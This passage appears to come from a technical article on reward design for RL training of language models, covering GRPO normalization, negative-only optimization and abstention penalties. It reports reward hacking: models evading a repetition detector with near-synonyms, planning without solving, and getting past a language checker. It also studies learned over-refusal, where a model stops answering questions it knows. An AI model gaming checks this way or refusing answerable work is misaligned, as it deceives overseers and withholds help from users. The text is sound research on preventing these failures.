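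Cheng and colleagues then gave these repetitive answers a reward of 0 instead of 1, which didn't help much. The 0 should have discouraged repetition, because their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. If half of those are correct, a 0 becomes −0.5. But the program that detected repetition looked for matching stretches of text, and it missed answers in which the model had learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. A larger penalty would not have fixed this, since it would still apply only to the answers the program detected.

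Using the sum of the step scores as the return caused another collapse, at about training step 25. Steps that planned a solution scored well and steps that carried it out often scored badly, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. This is the language-model version of an agent lingering to collect step rewards. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum kept training stable for at least 200 training steps.

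Wrongly rejecting correct answers seems to do less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repeated words that got past the language detector. Both then improved at the task, but later than usual. But if a checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the model can't learn from those questions.

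### A method that trusts only rejections

Many practical checkers are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a unit test is definitely wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that on three programming benchmarks, between 21 and 65 percent of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

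The method therefore only lowers the probability of rejected answers and doesn't reinforce accepted ones. It includes two safeguards against the instability of negative-only training.

The push on each rejected answer depends on how far the model has already moved away from it. Let Δ be the log-probability of the answer now minus its log-probability under the original model. The push is proportional to

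2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where β is a positive constant. This equals 1 when the answer is as likely as it was originally, and it shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. The method thus stops suppressing an answer that it has already suppressed enough.

The method also multiplies the push by the share of answers in the group that passed the checks. This factor is 0.25 if 4 out of 16 passed and zero if none did, because the group then contains no sign of a better alternative.

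Xu and colleagues compared this with GRPO and with the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues on five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics. These are the average pass@16 scores in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Weighted, with correct answers at a low weight | 50.7 | 48.8 |
| Rejected answers only | 52.9 | 52.1 |

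In a separate test, removing the group factor made the results worse, which supports the idea that suppression needs some evidence of an alternative.

The advantage of the negative-only method depends on having many attempts. On the CodeContests benchmark, Qwen3-4B solved 37 percent of problems on its first attempt after training with GRPO, but only 27 percent after training with the negative-only method. With 512 attempts, it solved 49 percent after GRPO and 67 percent after the negative-only method. GRPO is the better choice if users will see only one answer.

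Xu and colleagues acknowledge that negative-only learning shows the model what to avoid but doesn't specify where the removed probability should go. The group factor makes updates more cautious when good alternatives are scarce, but where the probability goes still depends on the model's existing probabilities.

### How group scores distort a penalty

The negative weights discussed so far come from ordinary wrong answers. A designer may also want an explicit penalty, for example, when a model breaks a required format or uses a forbidden tool. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so the size of such a penalty has unexpected effects.

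Take one group with three answers that finish, idle and leave. These are the group-relative advantages for different exit rewards:

| Reward for leaving | Finish (reward 1.0) | Idle (reward 0.6) | Leave | Gap between finishing and idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 | 0.46 |
| −10 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −1.41 | 0.08 |
| −100 | 0.711 | 0.703 | −1.414 | 0.008 |

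With the original rewards, an idle answer has no effect. With a penalty of −10 for leaving, it gets almost as much encouragement as a finished one, and the gap between them shrinks to about a sixteenth of its original size. A large penalty removes nearly all the information about which of the other answers was better, yet it barely changes the weight on leaving, because the standard deviation grows along with the penalty.

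Some programs divide by the sample standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its analysis of GRPO. In a group of three, this reduces a weight of 1.22 to 1.00, but it shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the distortion remains.

The effect is worse when idling is common. Suppose a group of eight contains one finished answer, six idle ones and one exit. With an exit reward of 0.2, the finished answer has a weight of 2 and the idle ones have zero. With an exit reward of −10, the finished answer's weight drops to 0.47, while each idle answer's rises to 0.36, or 2.17 across all six. If a seventh idle answer replaces the exit, the finished answer gets 2.65 and each idle answer gets −0.38. The distortion therefore lasts only while groups still contain exits, but idling can become much more common during that time.

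Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the gap between finishing and idling at 0.4. But if exiting earns a reward of −10, the weights for finishing, idling and exiting become 3.8, 3.4 and −7.2, so one exit can cause a very large update. Using a smaller penalty is usually better.

GRPO also magnifies tiny penalties. If eight answers all fail and one gets an extra penalty of 0.01, that answer gets a weight of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A penalty of 10 would give the same weights.

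*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed how destructive even a small bonus can be. The agents were language models doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. They received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The bonus could change the total reward by at most 0.1 per episode.

When every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences between their total rewards came from this reward, so dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable. Their predictions became nearly perfect, but their success rate fell to almost zero. Reducing the reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and the final success rate was 1 percent or less with all three values.

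Removing only the division restored success to the level of training without the prediction reward. All of Wang's runs also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and those without the prediction reward didn't collapse. So a small penalty isn't always dangerous under GRPO, but a small reward term can still have a large effect.

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding several reward terms together can give a correct answer a negative weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting adds 0.5. In a group with six correct, well-formatted answers, one correct but badly formatted answer and one wrong, badly formatted answer, the average reward is 1.25. The correct but badly formatted answer earns 1, which is below the average, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Logging the weights on correct answers separately will show whether this is happening.

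### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

Language models often guess when they don't know an answer. One remedy is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −P for a wrong answer. The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above P / (1 + P). This threshold is 50 percent when P is 1 and 82 percent when P is 4.5.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4.5, and abstaining earns 0. If the model gets 95 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones right, answering an easy question earns 0.73 on average and answering a hard one earns −3.95. If half the questions are easy, the best policy answers only those and averages 0.36 per question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that training can instead produce a model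 that refuses nearly everything.

But a model that starts by answering every question averages −1.61. The updates on hard questions push it strongly toward abstaining, and because the same weights handle all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. Its average reward rises to 0 as it stops answering, so the reward curve looks like steady improvement.

Training usually includes a KL penalty, which is supposed to hold the model close to its original behaviour. Let a be the probability of answering, v the score that determines it, and v₀ that score in the original model. For a single question, the two forces on v are

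- reward: a(1 − a) · (expected reward for answering)
- KL penalty: a(1 − a) · β · (v₀ − v)

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the signal that would teach it to answer easy questions disappears, and so does the force that would pull it back. An entropy bonus fades in the same way.

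The proof holds only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share the part of the network that determines whether to answer, and the model can choose to abstain during training. A policy with a separate score for each question doesn't collapse in this analysis.

Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. On 500 test questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100 percent to below 1 percent within ten updates, in all three seeds. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

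A control run omitted the reward updates from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at essentially 100 percent. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. These runs subtracted a baseline but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the division can't have caused the collapse.

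The silence isn't necessarily permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, then answered about one time in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 updates. It began answering again between updates 6,300 and 7,900. That was a single run, and the smaller model did not recover within 8,000 updates.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when the model rarely answers. If it answers in one of eight attempts and abstains in the rest, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The effective penalty is always 1, so the threshold for answering drops to 50 percent. With a penalty of 4.5, the model then learns to answer some questions it has a 50 to 82 percent chance of getting right, although the designer wanted it to abstain from them all. How often it answers them depends mainly on the group size.

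Discarding groups in which every attempt abstained and drawing new ones doesn't prevent collapse. Each update is larger but takes proportionally more attempts, so the model collapses after about the same number of attempts.

### Moving the penalty out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and also report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

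α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is largest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system shows an answer only if the confidence is above the chosen threshold. The model can't stop answering during training, so the signal never disappears.

The weight α on correct answers should be above 1. Without a term that rewards correct answers, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 0.3 confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1.00 by always answering wrongly with zero confidence. With α = 2, the first strategy scores 1.39 and the second still scores 1.00, so the model gets a higher reward for the more accurate answers.

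With α = 2, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98 percent of questions, and its accuracy reached 94 percent, again in a single run. The confidence came from a small linear readout of the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with confidence that the model states in words.

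Another option is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty measures how surprising the new model's behaviour would be under the original model, and it stays finite even if the new model never answers. The reverse penalty measures how surprising the original model's behaviour would be under the new one, so it grows without limit as answering becomes rare. In the theory, this keeps the answer rate above a minimum roughly proportional to β.

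The experiments used one family of models, with training mixtures that the researchers designed to meet the conditions for collapse. They didn't test refusals in free-form text. Other groups have reduced false answers with a penalty of 1 without making their models refuse everything, possibly because answering every question in their training data didn't lose points on average. Before adding a penalty for errors, you can use the original model's accuracy to estimate whether answering every question would lose points on average. With a penalty of 4.5, any accuracy below 82 percent meets this first condition for collapse. During training, it helps to log the share of easy questions that the model answers, because the average reward can rise while that share falls to zero.
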